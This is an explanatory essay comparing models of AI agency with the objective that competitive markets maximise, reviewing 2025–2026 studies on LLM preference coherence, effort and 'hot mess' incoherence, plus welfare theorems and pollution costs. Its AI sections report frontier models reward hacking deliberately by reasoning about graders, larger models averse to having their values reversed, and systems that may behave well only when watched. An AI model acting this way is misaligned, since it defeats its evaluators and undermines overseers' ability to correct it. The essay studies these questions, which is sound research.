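Hubinger and colleagues warn that a network may have to learn to plan in order to predict people who plan, and could then use that ability for other purposes. The network could also play a character who is a maximiser. The predictor model fits less well after reinforcement learning, which can reward a network for results that no typical author would have produced.

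### Goals as predictions

In economics, an agent usually has beliefs about what is true and a separate utility function for what is good. Levine sets out an alternative from neuroscience in which goals are also probability distributions. The agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It chooses a policy π with a low value of

F(π) = Σ E[−log *g*(*x*)] − Σ I(*z*; *x*)

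The sums run over time steps. The expected surprise E[−log *g*(*x*)] is high if the policy leads to observations *x* that the agent doesn't want. The information term I(*z*; *x*) is how much the agent expects to learn from *x* about the hidden state of the world, *z*. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

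Without the information term, this agent would maximise expected utility, with log *g*(*x*) as its utility function. The term makes it value learning for its own sake, whereas an ordinary maximiser values information only if it might improve a later decision.

Suppose a robot's goal distribution gives warm readings a probability of 60% and cold readings 40%. A warm reading then has a surprise of 0.74 bits and a cold one 1.32 bits. The robot can visit a heated room, which is always warm, or a greenhouse, which is equally likely to be warm or cold depending on whether its heater works. It chooses the place with the lower score, which is the average surprise minus the information gained. The heated room scores 0.74. The greenhouse has an average surprise of 1.03 bits, but the reading also gives one bit of information about the heater, so the greenhouse scores 0.03 and the robot goes there. A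 maximiser with the matching utility function would choose the heated room, unless it could use the information later.

If the goal distribution instead gives warm readings a probability of 99%, the heated room scores 0.01 and the greenhouse 2.33, so the robot chooses the heated room too. A strong enough goal outweighs curiosity, and the agent then acts much like a maximiser, so this view is not reassuring in itself. It does suggest some particular failures, such as needless exploration. The robot could also satisfy its goal by warming its own thermometer, since the goal concerns observations. And the agent may do harm through error even when its goal is harmless, because it uses simplified beliefs to save computation. Levine offers the model as a mathematical description of agency, and whether training produces agents that fit it is still an open question.

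### The case for expecting maximisers

Defenders of the maximiser model can reply that businesses want agents that finish long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent has to find another route when its plan fails. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer could work out from its policy alone, to a good approximation, how its actions change its environment. The theorem is strong evidence against the idea that a robot with a fixed list of simple rules could do the work buyers want. It is weaker evidence for a fixed objective, since the agents in the theorem pursue whichever goal they are given.

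If strong maximisers tend to do damage, customers should also prefer milder systems. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. But customers will mostly avoid damage that they notice and have to pay for, so Grace expects them to buy systems more agent-like than would be best for society.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning rewards results, whatever method produces them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that earlier systems usually stumbled on ways to cheat, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and cheat on purpose. This is good evidence that models can pursue a result flexibly within a task, which is hard to explain by fixed habits or prediction alone. It is much weaker evidence that they have an objective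 that lasts from one task to the next. If each task is scored separately, training does not reward a plan whose benefits come only after the task ends. This limit is less reassuring as tasks grow from minutes to months.

The remaining reply is that pressure towards coherence gives an agent with conflicting drives a reason to resolve them. This is most convincing when two drives compete for the same resource. But the agent might have to give up some of its present values to adopt a single utility function, and it could manage the conflict in other ways, much as people set working hours to protect their evenings.

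An agent that tries to repair its inconsistent preferences may also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to rank them equal to pears, but its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that most repairs would do better than this, but doesn't know how much better.

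A stronger version of the reply is that a system with mixed values could design a successor with a single objective, either by mistake or because competitors were doing so. The rival models mostly describe what training produces directly, so they give little reason to rule this out.

One system may also fit several models. A language model might play characters in conversation and pursue test scores when it writes code. Levine says that a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance. Without one, the best way to choose between the models is to look for behaviour they don't predict.

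| Model | Predicted failure | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of a fixed objective | It pursues one outcome by new routes and resists correction | Its apparent goal changes with the wording or setting, even though it plans well |
| Context-triggered values | A value is active in the wrong situation or inactive in the right one | One goal predicts its choices across unrelated situations |
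| Bounded services | One service fails, or several combine badly | Narrow services pursue aims outside their tasks |
| Predictor that plays characters | The text brings out a harmful character | The same goal persists whichever character it plays |
| Pseudo-agent | It misapplies familiar routines and misses better options | It regularly finds strange new routes to the same outcome |
| Active predictor | It tampers with its sensors, explores needlessly or acts on false beliefs | It never gives up anything for information it can't use |
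| Heylighen's mix of learned values | It flatters users, helps criminals or takes unethical steps to be useful | Training on a single objective produces a capable, adaptable general agent |

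## Tests of whether current AI systems maximise a fixed objective

A language model that maximised a fixed objective would make choices that fit one utility function and keep the same preferences when someone reworded the question. It would also act on the preferences it expressed, unless it was hiding its real ones. Researchers tested these predictions in 2025 and 2026. Failing the tests would count against describing current systems as maximisers, though not necessarily later ones. A model could also pass them without being dangerous.

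### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model could answer only A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

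They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *x* has an average utility of 1.0, *y* has one of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The fraction is then 0.6/0.6 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 84%, so the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities comes close to the observed choices, the preferences aren't coherent.

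Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular. A model that chose at random would produce a circular preference 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices are circular.

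The larger models also came closer to following expected utility. The utility they assigned to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the question included no probabilities. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of their utilities for individual candidates winning.

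Some of the preferences are disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect a maximiser to have this aversion, but Mazeika and colleagues say that it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The larger models generally disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

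GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1*t*), where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which is worth only $682 to it. But if both payments are five years further away, they are worth $143 and $183 to it, so it prefers the larger one. After five years, it will switch to preferring the $1,000. A single formula describes this agent's preferences at any moment, but the agent doesn't pursue one fixed objective over time.

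These were all answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers also asked open-ended ones, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is much better than chance. But the choices had no consequences, and a model could answer consistently by repeating opinions it had learned from text.

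### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models from 10 providers choices with slightly more consequence. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it chose. In one experiment, the options were a task and a version twice as long. In others, they were two questions, mostly from the website Quora, or two pieces of professional work.

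The models were more likely to pick the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Nearly all of them preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when free to choose any topic. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67.

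Several models also had a large bias towards either the first or the second option listed. Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive pieces of professional work by odds of about 257 to 1. Because the researchers randomised the order, a model that always took the first option would in effect choose at random between the tasks, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. The trend towards coherence could therefore come partly from a decline in position bias.

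When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional work it was −0.25 across the 13 remaining models, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. They consider the results for all the models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is a fair way to test the maximiser model, since a maximiser's choices wouldn't depend on which option came first. But the results for all the models don't show whether capable models have better-organised values or just read both options more carefully. Models that reasoned before answering tended to have smaller biases. On questions, their average bias equalled odds of about 1.7 to 1, compared with 3.8 to 1 for models that didn't.

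The argument for AI risk requires a model to have an objective about the world at large, and even perfectly coherent preferences between tasks would not establish that. A model may consistently prefer writing metaphors to sorting words without having a goal of increasing the number of metaphors in the world. Such preferences are at least as consistent with values triggered by particular contexts as with an objective about the world at large.

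The models also had similar preferences, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models in how they ranked question types. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar convergence in choices between outcomes and suspect that it comes from training on overlapping text. Wang and colleagues think that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in what companies reward, but they couldn't test where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before the later stages of training.

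### Judgements that no single utility function fits

Some software asks a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for something, then uses the estimates to choose on that person's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce such estimates. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

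They first asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The answers should agree if the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price.

Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $260 for a room by the station and up to $340 for a room by the sea. The station room costs $200 and the sea room costs $300, so the person would gain $60 from the first and $40 from the second. The sea room would have to be $20 cheaper for the two to be equally attractive. If the model instead estimates that they would be equally attractive if the sea room cost $10 more, then its maximum prices favour the station room but its estimate of the price change favours the sea room.

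The researchers asked every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreement from random variation. For all six models, they rejected the claim that a single utility function could fit the average answers for each person and type of item. With the best-fitting utilities, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. After allowing for chance, the two ways of asking gave different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. The answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons.

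These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model can rank three hotels consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how many dollars separate them. But the sizes of those differences determine which gambles an expected-utility maximiser accepts. The inconsistencies were also generally smaller when Ford and colleagues compared one direct answer with a chain of answers to the same kind of question. High coherence when questions are asked in one way is therefore weak evidence of coherence across several ways of asking.

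The study is also limited as evidence about a model's own objective because the models were estimating what somebody else would want. A maximiser could be a poor judge of other people's taste in hotels. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study didn't measure whether they are more consistent than the models.

### Whether preferences affect effort

A utility function that predicts a model's answers might not influence anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving the lives of people or animals. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

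They then asked the same models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was among the model's highest-ranked in one version of the prompt and among its lowest-ranked in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

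Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8%. When one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled", the work from the "world-class" prompt won 61.2%.

The models did better when told to try harder, so they weren't already doing their best. This answers a possible objection to the main comparison. Most of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, so a maximiser that didn't count effort as a drawback would do its best for them as well as for the high-ranked ones, and the two versions would tie. Outcomes the models ranked highly also gave no advantage over the ordinary prompt used in the test of exhortation. Even an offer to save 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated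 prize.

The models might not have believed the offer, but they weren't ignoring the text about the sponsor. Work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for an unspecified prize, excluding outright refusals. The models may have expected the harm and made less effort, or their training may have taught them to give worse responses to anything that mentions such causes. Neither explanation requires them to be maximising the utilities fitted to their choices.

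The study is good evidence that utilities measured this way don't act as incentives for better writing, but weaker evidence about choices between actions. A person who works equally hard for every client may still have strong views about which clients to accept. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Choices between actions matter more to the argument for AI risk than the quality of an essay does, since an AI could seek power without writing any better than usual.

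The results also don't cover the most capable systems, which the researchers left out because of their cost. They tested reasoning only on the essays, where it made no difference.

### The "hot mess" hypothesis

A more capable AI might still fail because it pursues the wrong goal, or because it pursues no goal consistently. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that the second kind of failure becomes more typical as intelligence increases.

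His evidence was a survey in which some people ranked a list of animals, humans, AI models and human organisations by intelligence, and others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, including organisations, the entities that one group thought more intelligent were usually those that the other group thought less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, and those who judged coherence often disagreed. The goals of a complicated organisation may also be harder to recognise than those of a simple one, so a firm could look incoherent to outsiders while steadily pursuing a goal.

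Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter.

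The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how an AI would respond to being disconnected. For each software repair, the researchers recorded which software tests the model's code passed.

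The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half.

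This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more. Long answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

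In a more artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

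One suggestion is that variance normally builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose each step of a task pushes the result off course by an independent random amount with a variance of 1. After 100 steps, the variance is 100. If the system instead removes half of its deviation before each new step, the variance settles at about 1.33, no matter how long the task lasts. The broad definition of an optimiser requires this ability to return to a target after a disturbance. So whether long tasks make a system incoherent depends on how well it can detect and undo its mistakes, and some actions can't be undone.

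Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their summary of the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The paper doesn't extend this reassurance to goals that people do train for. It divides bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. If greater capability removes the variance and the first gap, most of the remaining error will come from the misspecified objective, so the paper recommends more work on reward hacking. The maximiser argument also usually starts from a misspecified objective, so the paper bears mainly on the version in which a system acquires an unrelated goal by accident.

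### What a share of error can't show

Variance can make up most of a system's error even when the error is very small. Suppose an old delivery drone lands 10 metres east of the doorstep on average, with a variance of 4. Its mean squared error is 10² + 4 = 104, and variance accounts for about 4% of it. A new drone lands 0.1 metres off on average, with a variance of 0.09. Its mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and variance accounts for 90% of it. The new drone is far better at reaching the doorstep, but it counts as much more incoherent when incoherence is measured as the share of error due to variance.

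An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to how the paper measures incoherence. By that measure, a superintelligence that almost always achieved a harmful goal, with a few small random slips, could count as highly incoherent. A rock would count as perfectly coherent, and so would a broken program that gives the same answer to every question.

The critique also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small network that can't follow the downhill path isn't pursuing a rival goal, and a language model that always gets a chemistry question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to answer it. A falling share of bias in such tests may only show that larger models have learned more. The tests also reveal little about an AI that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched, since its answers would contain neither kind of error.

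According to the critique, the original announcement was misleading about the effect of model size. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For example, in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of variance on general-knowledge questions fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

Hägele and colleagues also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because almost none of the possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective. The critique replies that almost none of them write grammatical English either, but training produces systems that do. This is a good reply, because a property's rarity among all possible systems matters little if developers are selecting for it, and they are trying hard to build systems that can finish long tasks.

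In the comments on the critique, one of the paper's authors accepted some of these points, including that parts of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that they hadn't studied whether a model's errors within a single attempt fit together. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised summary describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

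Another commenter defended a version of the original idea by comparing AI to a company. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, in the sense that its parts work together less efficiently than they could, but it is far more capable. An AI could likewise waste much of its ability on conflicting projects and still overpower people with the rest. On this view, incoherence weakens the prediction that an AI will pursue a single goal, but it isn't a reason to think the AI is safe.

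### What models do with free time

Most of these tests give a model a question and record its answer. Wang and colleagues also gave their 20 models "free time" with no task. When the models could only write, another language model classed 84% of their essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. When the models had a computer and web access, their behaviour varied much more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy. More capable models did more in each session and covered a wider range of topics.

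A maximiser with an objective about the world might have used such a session to learn something useful or acquire resources. None of the reported activities suggests this, but the evidence is weak because each session lasted at most ten turns, which left little to gain, and the models may have suspected a test. The change from reflective essays to pictures and news is easier to explain if different settings bring out different habits or characters.

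The same systems can look much more like maximisers when they have a score to pursue, as when recent models reason about how a grader works and then deliberately cheat. This contrast is better explained by an objective that comes with the task than by one the model carries from task to task. The models could still have a lasting objective that concerns scores, since the free sessions offered nothing to score. A sharper test would give a model several unrelated tasks in a row and check whether it ever accepts a lower score on one to gain an advantage in another.

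## What competitive prices maximise and what they leave out

Economists can prove which total an idealised market's prices maximise, whereas researchers have to infer a language model's objective from its choices.

### Efficient but not necessarily good

The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other use of the same resources would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. It assumes that everyone takes prices as given, that buyers know what they are buying, that everything people care about has a price, and that people always want a little more of something.

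The proof is short for an economy that only trades existing goods. Suppose another way of sharing out the goods would make one person, Ann, better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new share must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something more. The new shares would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because both consist of the same goods at the same prices.

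An economy in which one person owns everything is also efficient, since any gift to the others would make the owner worse off. In a paper presented in 1952, Arrow and Debreu cite the converse result that a competitive equilibrium can produce any efficient outcome if wealth is distributed the right way before trade begins. This second welfare theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first, such as the absence of large economies of scale.

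### A weighted sum of utilities

Efficiency alone doesn't give us a quantity that the market maximises. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, supplied one. He proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises

W = Σ α*i* × u*i*

where u*i* is person *i*'s utility and the weight α*i* is 1 divided by the utility that person would get from an extra pound.

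Suppose an extra pound adds 1/90 to Ann's utility and 1/10 to Ben's. Their weights are then 90 and 10, so a pound adds 1 to the weighted total whoever receives it. If everyone has the same utility function and each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, richer people have larger weights. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read:Takashi Negishi (1960)* concludes that the market gives most weight to the desires of those who need goods and services least.

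Some economists have deliberately used these weights in computer models. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), William Nordhaus and Zili Yang adjusted the weights in a climate policy model so that extra consumption counted equally in every region. A transfer from a rich region to a poor one can't raise the weighted total, so the policies the model selects never include one.

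The weights also depend on how we measure utility. If we multiplied all of Ben's utilities by ten, his weight would fall to a tenth of its value, but he would still buy the same things. We can't say his weight is too low without comparing his gains with Ann's on a common scale, which their purchases don't provide. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an exact total, but less so when one person is ill and the other isn't.

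Negishi's result doesn't let us name the quantity in advance, because people's incomes depend on wages and prices, so we learn the weights only by finding the equilibrium. But we can name it if everyone starts with a fixed budget. *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) showed that an economy with fixed incomes has a social welfare function if people's utilities are concave and homogeneous. Homogeneous means that doubling the quantity of every good always multiplies utility by the same factor. For utilities that double, the equilibrium maximises

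Σ B*i* × log u*i*

where B*i* is person *i*'s budget. Economists call this the Eisenberg–Gale problem, and *Matching Markets* (2021) gives the theorem for the case where each good adds a constant amount of utility per unit. The result fits Negishi's. If we measure Ann's utility as log u, an extra pound is worth 1 divided by her budget, so her Negishi weight is her budget.

### Bread and medicine

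Suppose a market has one unit of bread and one of medicine. Ann has £90 and always spends half of it on each. Ben has £10, is often ill, and always spends nine tenths of it on medicine. Together they spend £45 + £9 = £54 on medicine and £45 + £1 = £46 on bread, so those are the prices. Ben's £9 buys 9/54, or 16.7%, of the medicine.

If each had £50 and their tastes were unchanged, they would spend £25 + £45 = £70 on medicine, and Ben would get 45/70 of it, or 64.3%.

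| Budgets | Ben's medicine | Ann's medicine | Ben's bread | Ann's bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann £90, Ben £10 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| £50 each | 64.3% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

To check that the first row maximises the weighted total, let *b* be a person's bread and *m* their medicine. The utilities that produce these spending habits are *b*^0.5 × *m*^0.5 for Ann and *b*^0.1 × *m*^0.9 for Ben. Weighting their logarithms by 90 and 10 gives

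45 log *b*(Ann) + 45 log *m*(Ann) + log *b*(Ben) + 9 log *m*(Ben)

Moving a little medicine from Ann to Ben lowers the total at a rate of 45/*m*(Ann) and raises it at a rate of 9/*m*(Ben). The total is highest when these rates are equal, which happens when Ann has 5/6 of the medicine and Ben has 1/6. The same reasoning gives a 45 to 1 split of the bread. Both splits match the market's. With the medicine split this way, a little more of it would raise the total at a rate of 45 ÷ (5/6) = 54, which is the price of medicine. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) notes that this holds generally, so a good's equilibrium price is the rate at which the budget-weighted total would rise with slightly more of that good.

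Both rows of the table are efficient. Ben's tastes and illness are the same in both, and only the weights differ. A defender of markets can reply that the fault lies in the distribution of money, and that a transfer of £40 would correct it without anyone controlling the price of medicine. This is a good reply if governments can make such transfers without much loss of efficiency. In practice they mostly tax income and spending, which changes how much people work and buy.

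Anyone with a positive budget gets something, but someone with no money has a weight of zero, like an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The market can leave that person with nothing without reducing the weighted total.

The same equilibrium can also be described as a minimum. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) shows that equilibrium prices minimise a weighted sum of the utilities that people would expect to reach if they could buy whatever they could afford. In the example with £90 and £10, suppose that the two prices must add up to £100. If both were £50, Ann and Ben would plan to buy 1.08 units of medicine, which is more than exists, so they couldn't both reach the utility they expected. The budget-weighted sum of their expected log utilities is lowest when medicine is £54 and the other good is £46, and at those prices there is just enough of each good for their plans.

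What the market maximises depends on the numbers we use to represent people's preferences. In an example from *Yquilibrium* (2023), one person's utility is *x*√*y* and another's is √*x* × *y*. With equal incomes and one unit of each good to share, each person gets two thirds of their favourite good and one third of the other, for a total utility of 0.77. Giving everything to one person would raise the total to 1, so the market isn't maximising the sum. If we replace both utilities with their logarithms, the market does maximise the sum, although neither person's choices change. The market therefore behaves only as if it were maximising a total, which we choose to fit the outcome.

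### Costs that have no price

The first welfare theorem fails when something people care about has no price. Suppose coffee growers pollute a river and pay nothing for it. Buyers would pay 40 − *q* pounds for the *q*-th tonne of coffee, growing that tonne costs 10 + *q* pounds, and each tonne does £6 of damage to people downstream.

- In the market, 40 − *q* = 10 + *q*, so growers produce 15 tonnes.
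- With the damage included, 40 − *q* = 16 + *q*, so the best quantity is 12 tonnes.

The last three tonnes cost more than they are worth. The excess rises steadily from nothing at 12 tonnes to £6 at 15, so the total loss is ½ × 3 × 6 = £9.

At 15 tonnes, growers and buyers together gain £225, the most they can, while people downstream lose £90. At 12 tonnes, growers and buyers gain £216 and people downstream lose £72. The harm therefore comes from successfully maximising what growers and buyers care about, as it must for the claim about markets to hold. But production stops at 15 tonnes because further coffee isn't worth its price, so the damage doesn't grow without limit. The net gain at 15 tonnes is also only £9 lower than at 12, a tenth of the £90 damage, because most of the coffee is worth growing despite the pollution. A large estimate of pollution damage therefore doesn't tell us how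 much a better policy would save.

### Absent buyers and manufactured wants

People who aren't born yet can't bid for anything. Cropper and Park, in *Incorporating Air and Water Pollution into the National Income and Product Accounts*, report that 30% of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air in 2300. Today's fuel prices include the harm to people living then only if people alive now care enough to pay for it or governments add it to the price.

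Anyone who estimates this harm has to decide how much later damage counts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a discount rate of

ρ + η × *g*

where ρ discounts the future simply for being later, *g* is the growth of income per head, and η reflects how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At a constant 1.5% a year, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £23 today. At 2.5%, it counts as about £8. With a near-term rate of 2%, the EPA's estimate is $193 a ton for 2020, which puts the damage from that year's US emissions at $1.12 trillion.

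Even this correction uses budget weights. Cropper and Park explain that the estimate values heat deaths abroad in proportion to each country's income per head, so a death in a country with a tenth of the US income counts about a tenth as much as an American one. The formula accounts for a dollar being worth less to richer people in the future, but the valuation of deaths doesn't account for a dollar being worth more to poorer people today.

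A market with endless generations can also be inefficient, even without externalities. Suppose everyone has ten loaves when young and none when old, and bread doesn't keep. The young won't lend to the old, who will be dead before they can repay. If each young generation gave some bread to the old, everyone could be better off, because each giver would later receive bread. But people can't sign a contract with a generation that doesn't exist yet. The proof of the welfare theorem fails here because it compares the total cost of two ways of dividing the goods, and that total may be infinite.

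The welfare theorems also take people's wants as given, although sellers spend heavily on changing them. Suppose the river is clean, but advertising persuades buyers to pay £6 a tonne more for coffee than they will think it was worth once they have drunk it. Its real value is then 34 − *q*, and the best quantity is again 12 tonnes, but the market supplies 15. The loss is £9 as before, but it now falls on the buyers, so it isn't an externality.

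Deciding which wants are the real ones is difficult. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, so satisfying them is weak evidence that people benefit. Friedrich Hayek replied that people also learn their taste for literature from others, and that this doesn't make the taste worthless. His reply refutes the claim that every learned want is suspect, but it is less convincing for purchases that buyers regret.

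### How large the omissions are

Hayek accepted that prices can leave out environmental damage, as Chicago Policy Review's *When Costs Outweigh Benefits* (2012) points out, so the dispute is mostly about how much they leave out and what to do about it. The best-known industry-by-industry estimate is in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011).

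The researchers started with an official inventory of about 10,000 sources of six air pollutants in 2002. A computer model estimated where the pollution went, who was exposed to it, and how it affected health, crops, buildings and scenery. The researchers added one ton of one pollutant at one source, ran the model again, and treated the increase in national damage as the price of a ton from that source. They repeated this 60,000 times, multiplied each price by actual emissions, and compared each industry's total damage with its value added, which is the value of its output minus that of its inputs other than labour, land and capital.

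Pollution did $184 billion of damage a year, excluding carbon dioxide. In seven industries, the damage exceeded value added. Coal-fired power stations did $53 billion of damage, 2.2 times their value added, and about 95% of this came from early deaths. The estimate is sensitive to how the model links pollution to deaths and how it values them. Under other assumptions, coal's ratio of damage to value added ranges from 0.8 to 5.6, though the ranking of industries barely changes.

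The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* explains that a ratio above 1 means an industry pollutes more than it would if it paid for the damage. It doesn't mean that the industry should close. If the industry did pay, its prices would rise and its output would usually fall, which would change both the numerator and the denominator. Sewage treatment has a ratio of 4.7, perhaps partly because its fees understate what clean water is worth.

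Much of the damage from coal was avoidable. The United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations by issuing tradable permits, but Muller and colleagues argue that it issued far too many. For most plants, an extra ton of emissions caused damage worth more than the price of a permit. They estimate that the best limit would have reduced the damage by about $30 billion a year, while slightly increasing the cost of cleaner production.

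The total national damage depends heavily on how we value a death. Muller and colleagues counted the years of life each person lost, which gives less weight to the elderly, who suffer most of the deaths. Cropper and Park put the damage in 2002 at 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) on that basis, and at 4.4% if every death counts equally.

Later studies suggest that the damage has fallen substantially. *Toward the Measurement of Net Economic Welfare* estimates that it fell from $480 billion in 2002 to $350 billion in 2008, adjusted for inflation. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* finds that it fell from about 30% of output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. The studies use different methods, so their figures don't form a single series.

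The decline hasn't been continuous. Clay and Muller found that fine-particle pollution rose between 2016 and 2018, and they associate the increase with 9,700 additional deaths in 2018. They considered economic growth, wildfires and weaker enforcement of the Clean Air Act as possible causes. The World Bank's *The Global Health Cost of PM2.5 Air Pollution* puts the worldwide health damage from fine particles at $8.1 trillion in 2019, or 6.1% of world GDP. That figure covers exposure from all sources, including wildfires and people's own stoves, so only part of it measures what market prices leave out.

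### Taxes, permits and bargaining

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. A tax of £6 a tonne on the coffee growers raises their cost to 16 + *q*, and the market then produces the best quantity, 12 tonnes. The government could get the same result by issuing permits for 12 tonnes and letting growers trade them.

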